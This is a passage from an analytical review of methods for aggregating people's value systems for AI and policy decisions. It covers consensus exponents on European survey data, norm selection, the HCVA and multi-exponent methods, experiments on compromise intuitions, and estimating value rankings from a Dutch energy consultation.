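With equal influence, religiosity leads at every exponent in the table. Its lead at $p = 1$, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call "barely noticeable", is really a tie. The weight for religiosity is below 0.5 in 17 countries and above 0.5 in the other 17. The two countries in the middle are Lithuania (0.48) and Russia (0.51), and every number between theirs gives the same total distance. The program returned 0.504, but it could just as well have returned 0.49, which would have put permissiveness first. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a later version of the data covers 36 countries and 59,438 respondents, and two extra countries can be enough to break such a tie. The lead at $p = 2$ is more solid because the religious countries are further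 from 0.5 than the others. Georgia is 0.44 above it, while Czechia is only 0.28 below.

When countries are weighted by population, the order reverses at the lower exponents. Permissiveness leads with 0.556 at $p = 1$ and 0.505 at $p = 2$, and religiosity leads from $p = 3$. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the change to populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, where most respondents do not consider religion important. The result at $p = 2$ is the population-weighted average of the national shares, so an estimated 49.5% of people across all 34 countries call religion important. With the public almost evenly divided, it is not surprising that small technical choices decide which value wins.

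At $p = \infty$, the consensus is again the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, so two countries with about 2% of the combined population determine the "egalitarian" result. Religiosity would still lead without Georgia, because the upper extreme would then be Montenegro (0.87) and the midpoint 0.545. Permissiveness would come first only if the seven most religious countries were removed.

Other pairs of countries set the extremes for the interpretations. For parenthood, the pair is Azerbaijan and Iceland, among both religious and non-religious respondents. Non-religious Azerbaijanis rate it at -0.85 and non-religious Icelanders at 0.70, so any consensus is at least 0.775 from one of them. This is the widest split among the interpretations, so the consensus on the others can vary somewhat without increasing the largest gap. Under permissiveness, for example, the consensus on divorce could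 be anywhere between about -0.02 and 0.33. At $p = \infty$, Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.234 for this number in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024. Both values are within this range and are optimal according to the formula.

The researchers chose to treat countries as the members of the group, but the program could combine individuals instead. Under the same coding, each person would have a weight of 1 or 0 for religiosity, with 49.5% of them at 1. The median would then be 0, the mean 0.495 and the midpoint 0.5, so permissiveness would get all the weight at $p = 1$ and the two values would tie at $p = \infty$. Religiosity therefore leads under the egalitarian rule only because the researchers grouped people by country. Of the three results, only the mean is the same for countries and individuals, provided that countries have influence in proportion to their populations.

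Lera-Leri and colleagues read the group's view of the two actions directly from the consensus interpretations. With equal influence, these are negative for homosexual parenthood and positive for divorce. With influence by population, they are positive for both actions at $p = 1$. Lera-Leri and colleagues do not combine the interpretations with the weights, but the weighted sum from the Swiss example does, giving each action a single score. With influence by population, homosexual parenthood scores 0.11 at $p = 1$, -0.03 at $p = 2$ and -0.12 at $p = \infty$. Permissiveness still ranks first at $p = 2$, so a decision-maker who looked only at the top-ranked value could easily expect a positive score there. With equal influence, the score for homosexual parenthood is negative at all four exponents. Divorce gets a positive score in every case, so that conclusion is much more robust to the analysts'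 choices.

### The transition point

A number such as $p = 2.5$ is hard for a city council to interpret, so Lera-Leri and colleagues define a transition point, the exponent whose consensus is equally far from those at $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$. They call exponents below it utilitarian and exponents above it egalitarian. When population determines each country's influence, the consensus weight on religiosity at the transition point is 0.512, halfway between the weights at the two extremes, 0.444 and 0.580.

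The transition points for the weights and the interpretations both lie between 2 and 3 in the European data but differ, so with influence by population, $p = 2.5$ is slightly utilitarian for the weights and egalitarian for the interpretations. Lera-Leri and colleagues also look for a limit point, beyond which a higher exponent makes almost no difference. The limit point in the 2024 paper is 6 for the weights and 7 for the interpretations, compared with 13 and 15 for the corresponding parts of the Dutch energy data. The same exponent can therefore have a different label in another dataset.

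For this reason, they advise decision-makers to plot the whole range of exponents before choosing one. The plot shows how far each consensus is from the two ends, separately for weights and interpretations. The whole value system leans utilitarian below both transition points and egalitarian above both. Between them, one part leans utilitarian and the other egalitarian. A decision-maker who wants a consistent principle can choose an exponent outside that range or a separate exponent for each part.

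They also recommend looking at the residuals, which show the trade-off in choosing a higher exponent. For the weights with equal influence, moving from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduces the largest distance from 0.436 to 0.36, while the average distance only rises from about 0.181 to 0.186. Judged by these distances alone, the egalitarian result seems to have little downside.

Plotting is sensible, but a plot of distances doesn't show which value has the most weight or what happens to the options, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. With influence by population, religiosity overtakes permissiveness when its weight passes 0.5, before the transition point at 0.512. Some exponents in the "utilitarian" zone therefore give religiosity the most weight. A better plot would include the weights and the actions' scores.

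A decision-maker who sees a plot of the outcome for every exponent can pick the exponent that gives the outcome they already wanted. To guard against this, they could state and defend a principle first, then use the plot only to check how sensitive the result is to the exponent.

### From value systems to norms

Serramia and colleagues use the same survey to help a policymaker choose among norms, which are rules that permit, oblige or prohibit an action. Their method takes candidate norms and a value system and returns the combination of norms that best fits the values.

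They explain it with a game in which agents walk between two points and find rubbish in their way. There are two values, civility and timeliness, and civility counts twice as much. For each action, the designer judges both doing it and not doing it. Clearing the rubbish out of the way and into a bin scores 0.8 for civility, and leaving it scores 0. For timeliness the scores are -0.5 and 0.5. An obligation promotes a value by half the difference between the two judgements, which gives 0.4 for civility and -0.5 for timeliness. A prohibition has the same size with the opposite sign, and a permission counts as some fraction of an obligation, which the designer chooses. The score of a norm is the sum

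$$\text{score}(n)=\sum_v r(v)\,k(v,n)$$

where $r(v)$ is the weight of value $v$ and $k(v,n)$ is how far norm $n$ promotes it. Obliging agents to clear rubbish in their way scores $2 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Obliging them to clear all the rubbish they see scores 0, and permitting them to kick it aside scores -1, so the first norm wins. If timeliness counted twice as much instead, permission to kick the rubbish aside would win with a score of 1.

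With longer lists, the program searches for the set of norms with the highest total score. It excludes sets in which two norms contradict each other or one makes another redundant.

For the European case, Serramia and colleagues consider permitting or prohibiting divorce "when justified" and adoption by homosexual couples. The survey did not ask about refraining from these actions, so they assume that not doing something is as good as doing it is bad. They also give permissions the same weight as obligations. The degree to which a permission promotes each value then equals the interpretation from the survey.

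| Country | Religious respondents | Non-religious respondents | Permit adoption | Permit divorce | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 371 | 818 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Czechia | 374 | 1,361 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |
| Albania | 1,029 | 400 | -0.62 | -0.29 | Prohibit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that how a society interprets its values matters as well as how it ranks them. Sweden and Czechia both rank permissiveness first, for example, but religious Swedes are much more favourable to homosexual parents than religious Czechs are.

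The ranking has no effect here. Sweden's score for adoption is $0.31 \times 0.44 + 0.69 \times 0.61 = 0.56$. The first number in each product is a group's share of the respondents and the second is that group's average answer, so the question about religion cancels out and the sum is the average answer of all respondents. (Respondents who skipped a question could cause a small discrepancy.) A policymaker would get the same recommendations by checking whether the average answer falls on the favourable side of the scale. The value system could make a difference if the weights came from somewhere else, such as a question about how much each value matters to the respondent.

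The recommendations also depend heavily on where the coding places zero. The Czech score of 0.07 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.9 on the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. That small margin produces the same recommendation as Sweden's large one. In Albania, the average answer on divorce is about 4.2 on a scale from "never justified" (1) to "always justified" (10). The coding treats everything below 5.5 as opposition, so the program recommends prohibiting divorce even when it is justified. But someone who answers 4 presumably thinks some divorces are justified and has no obvious reason to want those banned. Similarly, the survey question used for adoption asked whether homosexual couples are equally good parents, not whether the law should let them adopt.

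Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and that it takes the value system and the candidate norms as given. They present the European case as a proof of concept.

### Acceptance

Neither exercise tests whether the people concerned would accept the result. The survey doesn't show, for example, whether Georgians or Czechs would tolerate a consensus 0.36 away from their position. Respondents described their own lives and opinions, and nobody showed them the consensus or the recommended norms.

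Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, warn that aggregation may impose an outcome, whereas deliberation encourages people to compromise voluntarily. They add that deliberation is slower and prone to groupthink, and that agreement on a value system would not guarantee agreement on the decisions that follow from it.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object that members cannot reject the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues compute. Their own method can divide the countries into blocs, and it limits each country's distance from the agreement. These limits build a form of consent into the mathematics but don't measure consent, because Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues derived them from the distances between the countries' value systems without asking anyone how much disagreement they would accept.

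## Letting respondents choose the aggregation principle

When countries are weighted by population, the 34-country data put permissiveness first at $p = 2$ and religiosity first at $p = 3$. Whoever sets the exponent therefore decides which value ranks first, and the respondents have no say. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregation only moves the moral choice somewhere else, often where it is harder to see. Aggregation appeals to researchers because it seems to spare them from building a contested moral theory into a machine, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. Baum and Slavkovik regard all of these as moral decisions.

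Trevorrow and Ajmeri respond by asking people about the principle as well as their values. They compare this to choosing the voting system for an election. Their method, Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation (HCVA), first calculates an exponent from people's preferences between principles, then uses it to combine people's value systems. They treat these preferences as specific to a context. For example, Bob, one of their invented citizens, wants egalitarian decisions in the local hospital but utilitarian ones about the metro.

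### From principle preferences to an exponent

A principle preference is a number between 0 and 1. Here, 1 means a complete preference for the egalitarian principle over the utilitarian one, 0 means the reverse and 0.5 means indifference. Alice, who is strongly egalitarian, has a preference of 0.9. The method has three steps:

1. The program combines everybody's principle preferences using the distance formula at $p = 1.0$, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on. It stops when another step changes the result by less than 0.005.
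2. It averages these results and finds the one closest to the average. The exponent that produced it becomes the group's exponent.
3. It combines people's value weights and their judgements of the options at that exponent.

The first step is repeated because any single exponent would favour one of the principles under discussion. For example, combining the preferences at $p = 1$ would let a majority decide whether to adopt majority rule.

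For their test, Trevorrow and Ajmeri use a European Social Survey question on whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. They count agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian, although the question is not about how to combine values. In Austria, 1,394 respondents gave egalitarian answers and 188 gave utilitarian ones, an egalitarian share of 0.88. The shares in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Czechia are 0.81, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.57. If these shares are treated as the preferences of five equal members over the two principles, the consensus is 0.81 at $p = 1$, 0.77 at $p = 2$ and 0.72 at $p = \infty$. The egalitarian exponent, $p = \infty$, produces the least egalitarian result because it gives the most influence to the outlier, Czechia.

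Trevorrow and Ajmeri concede that the method is not completely unbiased. They chose the threshold of 0.005 because it gave good results. A larger threshold would stop the program earlier, leaving mostly low exponents in the average. The choice of 0.1 steps also affects the average, since a different spacing would give some exponents more influence than others.

### The test on survey data

The test uses the value systems from the Swiss example, with tradition, hedonism and the EU-wide benefit scheme, averaged by country for 23 countries. HCVA selected $p = 2.5$. Trevorrow and Ajmeri compared its consensus with four others. Three used a single exponent, at $p = 1$, $p = 10$ (a stand-in for infinity) and $p = 2.2$ (the transition point). The fourth came from a method that uses several exponents at once, described in *A general approach for computing a consensus in group decision making* (Salas-Molina,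 Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023).

Each country "voted" for the consensus closest to its own value system. The Borda scores use each country's full ranking of the five.

| Method | Exponent | Weight for tradition | Support for the scheme | Borda score | First choices | Median residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.35 | -0.02 | 27 | 4 | 0.318 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 0.35 | -0.02 | 70 | 7 | 0.062 |
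| HCVA | 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 76 | 10 | 0.114 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 0.37 | -0.01 | 18 | 1 | 0.651 |
| Several exponents | none | 0.37 | -0.01 | 39 | 1 | 0.076 |

HCVA wins both votes, with the transition point a close second. Its median residual is worse (0.114 against 0.062), although its residuals vary slightly less between countries. HCVA's lead in first choices was larger when Trevorrow and Ajmeri replaced the countries with individual respondents. Its consensus was the closest for 23,004 of the 39,939 people, and the transition point's was the closest for 11,119.

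However, the choice of method makes little difference here, because all five put support for the scheme within 0.02 of zero, and a decision-maker would conclude from any of them that the group is indifferent. HCVA and the transition point have the same judgements of the scheme to two decimal places, so a country that prefers HCVA to the transition point is choosing a weight for tradition of 0.36 instead of 0.35. Recalculating support from these rounded figures gives about -0.004 for both.

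The residuals exaggerate the differences further. The egalitarian consensus and the one from several exponents are identical to two decimal places in every weight and judgement, yet their median residuals are 0.651 and 0.076. The raw distances could not differ by that much, because a country is almost equally far from two nearly identical points. Trevorrow and Ajmeri normalise the distances, which must magnify the small gaps. The residuals are therefore a poor guide to how much better off anyone would be under one method than another.

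Trevorrow and Ajmeri also ran eight tests with the real value systems but invented principle preferences. In one test every country was egalitarian, and in another every country was utilitarian, to varying degrees. The other six varied how well the consensus under a country's preferred principle suited its own values. The transition point won seven of the eight tests on both counts. It got 11 first choices to HCVA's 6 when all countries were egalitarian, and 15 to 4 when all were utilitarian.

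HCVA performed best only when countries' principles supported their own values most strongly. That case adds little independent confirmation because the scores of all five methods are identical to those from the real data. Trevorrow and Ajmeri conclude that HCVA works best when principles and values are closely aligned and is otherwise a robust second choice. But someone who cares about these scores and doesn't know whether principles and values are aligned would do better with the transition point, which doesn't require asking anyone about principles.

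A more basic difficulty is that the program computed these votes from distances between value systems rather than collecting them from people. Those distances leave out principle preferences, which HCVA is supposed to respect. Alice might well accept a consensus further from her own values because an egalitarian rule produced it, but a computed vote would record her as opposed. Adding principle preferences to the score would not help much, because HCVA would then do well partly by definition. To find out whether people consider a consensus more legitimate when they helped choose the principle, researchers would have to show them the consensus and ask.

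### Unanimous egalitarians

HCVA has a more serious problem, which is easiest to see when everyone agrees. Suppose every member of a group has a principle preference of 0.9, like Alice. The consensus preference is then 0.9 at every exponent. Moving from $p = 1.0$ to 1.1 changes nothing, so the program stops. Both results equal their average, so the two exponents tie. Unanimous egalitarians therefore get the same rule as unanimous utilitarians, and that rule is utilitarian or very close to it.

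The problem does not depend on unanimity. Take any group and reverse everybody's preference, so that $x$ becomes $1-x$. If $c_p$ was the consensus preference at exponent $p$, the new one is $1-c_p$, because all the gaps stay the same size:

$$\lvert (1-x_i)-(1-c_p)\rvert=\lvert x_i-c_p\rvert$$

The average of the results is reversed too, so the same result is closest to it and the program selects the same exponent. For the five countries above, the consensus preferences of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72 would become 0.19, 0.23 and 0.28. A largely egalitarian group and a largely utilitarian one would have their values combined in the same way. The exponent instead reflects the pattern of disagreement, such as how far an outlier pulls the consensus as $p$ rises.

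The published tests neither reveal this problem nor rule it out, because Trevorrow and Ajmeri do not report which exponents the method selected for the all-egalitarian and all-utilitarian groups. But the argument follows from the method as they describe it, and it undermines their explanation of the result on real data. They attribute HCVA's lead over the transition point to its use of countries' principle preferences, which they say broadly match countries' values. Yet the method would have selected 2.5 and produced the same consensus if every country had held the opposite view about equality.

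A designer could fix this by converting the consensus preference into an exponent. For example, $p = 1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the consensus preference for the egalitarian principle, gives 1 when everybody is fully utilitarian, 2 when the group is evenly split and infinity when everybody is fully egalitarian. An average preference of 0.77 would give an exponent of 4.4, and the reversed preference of 0.23 would give 1.3. The exponent rises with the preference for the egalitarian principle, as it should, but the same is true of many other formulas, and the survey answers give no reason to choose this one.

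### Several exponents at once

Salas-Molina and colleagues avoid having to find a single exponent. Each stakeholder can choose a principle, and the program looks for a consensus that does reasonably well by all the chosen principles together. In its basic form, it minimises

$$\sum_{p}\lambda_p\lVert Ax-b\rVert_p$$

where $\lVert Ax-b\rVert_p$ is the distance at exponent $p$ and $\lambda_p$ is the importance of that principle, for instance the number of people who support it. Salas-Molina and colleagues argue that $\lambda_p$ is easier to interpret than $p$. They could find a clear meaning only for the exponents 1, 2 and infinity, which leaves HCVA's 2.5 without one.

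The basic form does not work as intended. In their data, the distance is about 184 at $p = 1$ but only 4 at $p = \infty$, so the program all but ignores the second principle. Salas-Molina and colleagues therefore divide each distance by $\eta_p$, the smallest value it can have when the program considers that principle alone:

$$\sum_{p}\frac{1}{\eta_p}\lVert Ax-b\rVert_p$$

Each term now measures how much worse a consensus is than the best possible one by that standard. A consensus whose total distance is 10% above the minimum contributes 1.1 for $p = 1$, and one whose largest gap is 10% above the minimum contributes 1.1 for $p = \infty$.

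They tested this on judgements by seven people who use a forest in Lycksele, Sweden, for recreation. As part of a participatory forest plan, each person had compared the importance of five criteria, two at a time.

| Exponents | Average gap | Variance of gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 4.57 |
| Infinity | 3.03 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 1 and infinity, basic form | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 |
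| 1 and infinity, adjusted | 1.13 | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2 and infinity, adjusted | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.00 |

The adjusted combination of $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$ has the smallest possible largest gap, and its average gap is only slightly above the minimum. It does well on both measures because the solution at $p = \infty$ is often not unique. The one with an average gap of 3.03 was one of many, and adding $p = 1$ selects one with a smaller average gap. This is useful even to a committed egalitarian, who has no reason to want unnecessary disagreement among everybody else.

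The method is less convincing as a way of representing people's principles. The adjusted formula gives every principle the same weight, however many people support it. A designer could multiply each term by the share of people who support that principle, but adding up the terms would still be a utilitarian way to combine principles. An egalitarian might prefer to minimise the largest term, to limit how badly the outcome does by any one principle.

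### Which compromises people endorse

Another approach is to show people concrete compromises and ask which is best. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, did this with adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

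| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian who adds up the benefits would choose the second proposal. The third has the highest Nash product, which is calculated by multiplying the benefits. Other scenarios were about waiting times, travel times or years of life.

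Moore and colleagues generated the scenarios systematically instead of picking cases that suited one rule. They checked 19,657 combinations of the outcomes 1, 51 and 101, and found that the utilitarian and Nash rules led to different choices in only 162. They then tested participants on a selection of these, with cases where both rules led to the same choice as a control. Some participants saw a chart in which the utilitarian choice had the largest area, some saw one in which the Nash choice had the largest volume, and others saw both charts or neither. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to cases where the rules led to different choices. Random guessing would match each rule a third of the time.

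| Chart | Chose the Nash product | Chose the utilitarian sum | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Participants preferred the Nash product by a wide margin in every condition. Bias in the charts does not seem to explain this, because support was highest among people who saw the chart designed around the utilitarian sum. Only 42% of those without a chart picked the proposal that both rules recommended, so many participants probably struggled with the numbers. This matters for surveys, which usually ask about principles in words alone.

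People who chose the third proposal above may have just liked its equal shares. Moore and colleagues tested this with a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. They varied the penalty's weight from zero to the point where only inequality counted, and participants preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules disagreed. But at two settings the rules never disagreed, so the results could reflect either a preference for the Nash product or a moderate dislike of inequality. The researchers doubt that people multiply in their heads, and they leave open how people reach their answers.

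Participants also preferred the Nash product to a rule based only on the worst-off group. In earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues review, people chose the largest total over the best outcome for the worst off. Together, the results suggest that most people want a rule between these two extremes. Moore and colleagues place all three rules on one scale of aversion to inequality, with the utilitarian sum at 0, the Nash product at 1 and the rule for the worst off at infinity.

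A designer cannot convert results on that scale into a value of the exponent $p$, because participants compared benefits in dollars or years, whereas the distance formula compares disagreements about values. The Nash product also depends on where the scale starts. If every group were already saving 100 dollars per visit and the figures included that, the products for the second and third proposals would be about 4.1 million and 3.4 million, and the second would win. Scores from -1 to 1 are also a problem, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A designer applying the Nash product to value systems would first have to choose a baseline, and that choice could decide the outcome.

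The choice of rule may seldom matter in practice. In data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars, Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases (about 0.7%). The two rules disagreed in about 17% of cases when the outcomes were random numbers from 1 to 101. Moore and colleagues call such figures ballpark estimates because they depend heavily on how one turns a problem into numbers.

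### The regress of rules

If a city adopted the Nash product because most participants endorsed it, it would be using majority rule to choose the aggregation principle, and the minority could object to that. HCVA's designers faced the same difficulty one level up when they decided to average the results for many exponents, as did Salas-Molina and colleagues when they decided to add up adjusted distances. Asking respondents about these choices as well would require another rule for combining their answers.

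Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, illustrates these layers with a dispute about seatbelts. Some people think requiring them by law is a duty because it saves lives, and others find it repugnant because it restricts freedom. They may also disagree about how to settle the dispute, and about how to settle that disagreement. However many layers there are, a system's designers have to start with a choice they make without complete agreement or certainty. Robinson's later *The AI-design regress* (2025) argues that existing proposals for where to stop are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and offers a new strategy.

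The earlier paper distinguishes three kinds of solution to moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise solution treats people's views as claims on the outcome and looks for a fair balance between them. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right. In Robinson's example, Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they do not. An epistemic solution might give each view a probability of 0.5 and recommend donating, because neglecting a real duty would be much worse than giving away money unnecessarily.

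Trevorrow and Ajmeri present HCVA as a form of reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting moral judgements and principles to one another until they form a coherent view. Robinson classifies reflective equilibrium as an epistemic solution. But HCVA is a compromise, because it finds a position between people's answers without checking whether a judgement is plausible or fits with the others.

Whose answers a survey should collect depends on whether the answers are treated as evidence about ethics or as claims to a fair share of influence. If they are evidence, there is a case for giving more weight to people who have thought carefully about the question, or for leaving out those who misunderstood it. If they are claims, a representative sample matters more, and thoughtful respondents get no extra weight. A survey question about living standards could serve either purpose, so researchers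 who use one should decide which they intend.

Robinson does not think either kind of solution is better in general. A designer should compare the moral risk of each choice, meaning how likely it is to be wrong and how bad that would be. The comparison depends largely on the quality of the information. Inferring people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases may be riskier than consulting moral philosophers about a right to healthcare, but better data could reverse that judgement.

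Sometimes the regress is harmless because every rule gives a similar result. For the five countries above, the consensus preference lies between 0.72 and 0.81 whichever exponent the program uses, so the program can describe the group as mostly egalitarian without settling how to combine principles. When the rules diverge, a designer can limit the harm by keeping non-negotiable matters, such as anything that the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, out of the aggregation, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri suggest. That is a moral solution in Robinson's sense, because it would apply whatever the respondents said.

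## Value rankings estimated from point allocations and written reasons

A Participatory Value Evaluation, unlike the national surveys, covers a single decision. A government describes online the options it is considering, with their advantages and drawbacks. Residents then advise it by making choices under a constraint, such as a fixed number of points to divide, and explaining their choices. About 30,000 people in the Netherlands used this format to advise on relaxing COVID-19 lockdown measures. Itten and Mouter (2022), in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, estimate that such online consultations take each participant 20 to 40 minutes and cost roughly €25,000 to €50,000. A local citizens' assembly costs €50,000 to €100,000 and holds at most 250 people, but they can discuss the issue with one another.

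### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a consultation on the energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality where earlier renewable energy projects had met public resistance. Each participant could divide 100 points among six options and write a reason for every option they supported.

| Option | Average points | Most common value in the reasons | Mentions |
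|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership | 349 |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination | 305 |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness | 102 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape | 269 |
| Investing in storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness | 89 |
| Supplying energy to the rest of the country | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness | 58 |

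(The averages add up to about 93, so some participants must have left points unused.)

Each option combined several effects. According to the description that Itten and Mouter reproduce, large-scale generation would protect the landscape elsewhere and earn money that could keep a swimming pool or library open, but nearby residents might suffer from noise and falling house prices. A participant who gave this option twenty points could therefore have valued open countryside or swimming. Participants' backgrounds don't show which one mattered to them either, because age, gender, education, location and involvement in renewable energy together explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in points for each option.

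The written reasons are more informative than the point allocations. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one reason, for a total of 3,229. Four annotators marked words that referred to values and agreed on a list of 18 values, drawn from the texts rather than from an existing theory. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues kept five of these in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022): cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

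For simplicity, the demonstration includes only values with at least 250 mentions. The five that qualified account for just under half of all mentions. Which values qualify also depends on how finely the annotators divided them. Fair distribution of benefits and burdens had 185 mentions and equality had 113, so neither qualified, but a single fairness value combining them would have had 298. Fairness clearly mattered to some residents, since a forum of 12 citizens that interpreted the consultation for the municipal council recommended distributing costs and benefits fairly.

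### From points to a first ranking

The estimation starts with a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 wherever a value is relevant to an option and a 0 everywhere else. Everyone begins with the same matrix. A cell gets a 1 if annotators found the value in at least 20 participants' reasons for that option. To score a value, the program adds up the points that the person gave to the options with a 1 in that row:

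$$U(v)=\sum_o VO(v,o)\,c(o)$$

Here, $VO(v,o)$ is the entry for value $v$ and option $o$, and $c(o)$ is the number of points. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, give the example of a person who allocates 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points:

| Value | Municipality (30) | Residents (40) | Market (10) | Large-scale (20) | Storage (0) | Supplier (0) | Score |
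|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Cost-effectiveness comes first, then nature, then leadership and cooperation together, then self-determination. (The 2022 version, which Lera-Leri and colleagues reprint, has a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation. That would raise its score to 100, but annotators found only 17 mentions there, which is below the threshold.)

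Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column of the matrix, so it ranks first or joint first for everyone who uses all their points, however they divide them. The columns for the municipality and the residents are identical, with a 1 for all five values. Giving all 100 points to municipal leadership therefore produces the same five-way tie as giving them all to residents acting on their own. These were the two most popular options, and people supported them for very different reasons. The value of leadership was mentioned 349 times under the first option and 40 times under the second, but the matrix has a 1 for both.

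### Correcting the ranking with reasons

To produce more individual rankings, Siebert and colleagues draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. In their example, Alice values online privacy. She may still post a photo from a conference because social recognition matters more to her on that occasion, but one would expect her to bring up privacy when friends discuss sharing pictures. If she never treats it as a consideration, she probably doesn't value it. The program therefore trusts a person's reasons over their points when the two conflict. It makes three corrections in turn:

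1. It compares the reasons for different options. If a person supports the municipality for its leadership and the residents' option for self-determination, the first reason suggests that leadership matters more and the second suggests the opposite. The program resolves this by treating each value as relevant only to the option for which the person mentioned it.
2. It compares the reasons with the ranking so far. If a person mentions a value in support of an option, but the ranking puts an unmentioned value higher, the program changes the unmentioned value's entry for that option to 0.
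3. It breaks ties. If two values have the same score and the person mentions only one of them anywhere, that one goes first.

In the published example, leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the person mentions cooperation in at least one reason and never mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

The first two corrections can have much larger effects. Suppose the same person gives only two reasons, leadership for the municipality and self-determination for the residents' option:

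| Stage | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points alone | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| After the first correction | 100 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| After the second correction | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The first correction moves the person's two stated values to the bottom, because it removes entries only for values the person mentioned. The second correction returns them to the top by removing the 70 points that the other values had received from the same two options. Leadership and self-determination remain tied because the person mentioned both. Cost-effectiveness, which led at the start, keeps 30 points only because the person did not explain their support for the market and large-scale generation, so the program uses other people's reasons instead.

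This takes Scheffler's idea further than the example of Alice does. If Alice never mentioned privacy in any relevant discussion, that would be good evidence that she doesn't value it. Leaving it out of one short text box is much weaker evidence, since people tend to write about what distinguishes an option from the others. A resident could care deeply about the landscape and still write only about leadership when explaining their support for the municipal leadership option.

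The papers also differ on what happens when someone gives a reason that the starting matrix does not link to the option, such as cooperation for storage. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' description, the program adds a 1 for that link. In Liscio and colleagues' version, corrections can only change ones to zeros, so the person's points for storage never count towards cooperation.

### Comparison with human judges

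Two evaluators who were familiar with the consultation read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They could call a tie or say they didn't know. They did not see the program's rankings. Siebert and colleagues chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, because the other pairs could not show which method was better.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in about a quarter of them. Both gave a definite answer to the same comparison 269 times, but they agreed in only 122 (45%). Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even informed readers often drew different conclusions about a person's values from the same answers.

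On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as points alone did, compared with 3.31 times in the 2022 paper. Both papers used the same human judgements, so the difference must come from the estimates. The average ranking also changed. Self-determination moved from last place to third, although in the later version the bottom three values did not differ significantly from their neighbours in the ranking.

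The combined method seems to improve on points alone, but this is little evidence of whether the corrections help. A much simpler method, which ignores the points and counts how often a person mentions each value, did almost as well. The first correction alone did slightly worse than points alone, possibly because it lowers the values that people mention. Liscio and colleagues tried two orders for the corrections and kept the one that performed better, which gives the combined method a small advantage in the comparison.

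More importantly, the evaluators were not the participants and relied on the same written reasons as the program, so it isn't surprising that methods using those reasons agreed with them more often. The test shows that the program can interpret a person's answers somewhat as a human reader would, but not whether the participants would recognise their own values in the rankings. Liscio and colleagues say the best approach would be to ask the participants.

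### Asking participants to resolve ambiguities

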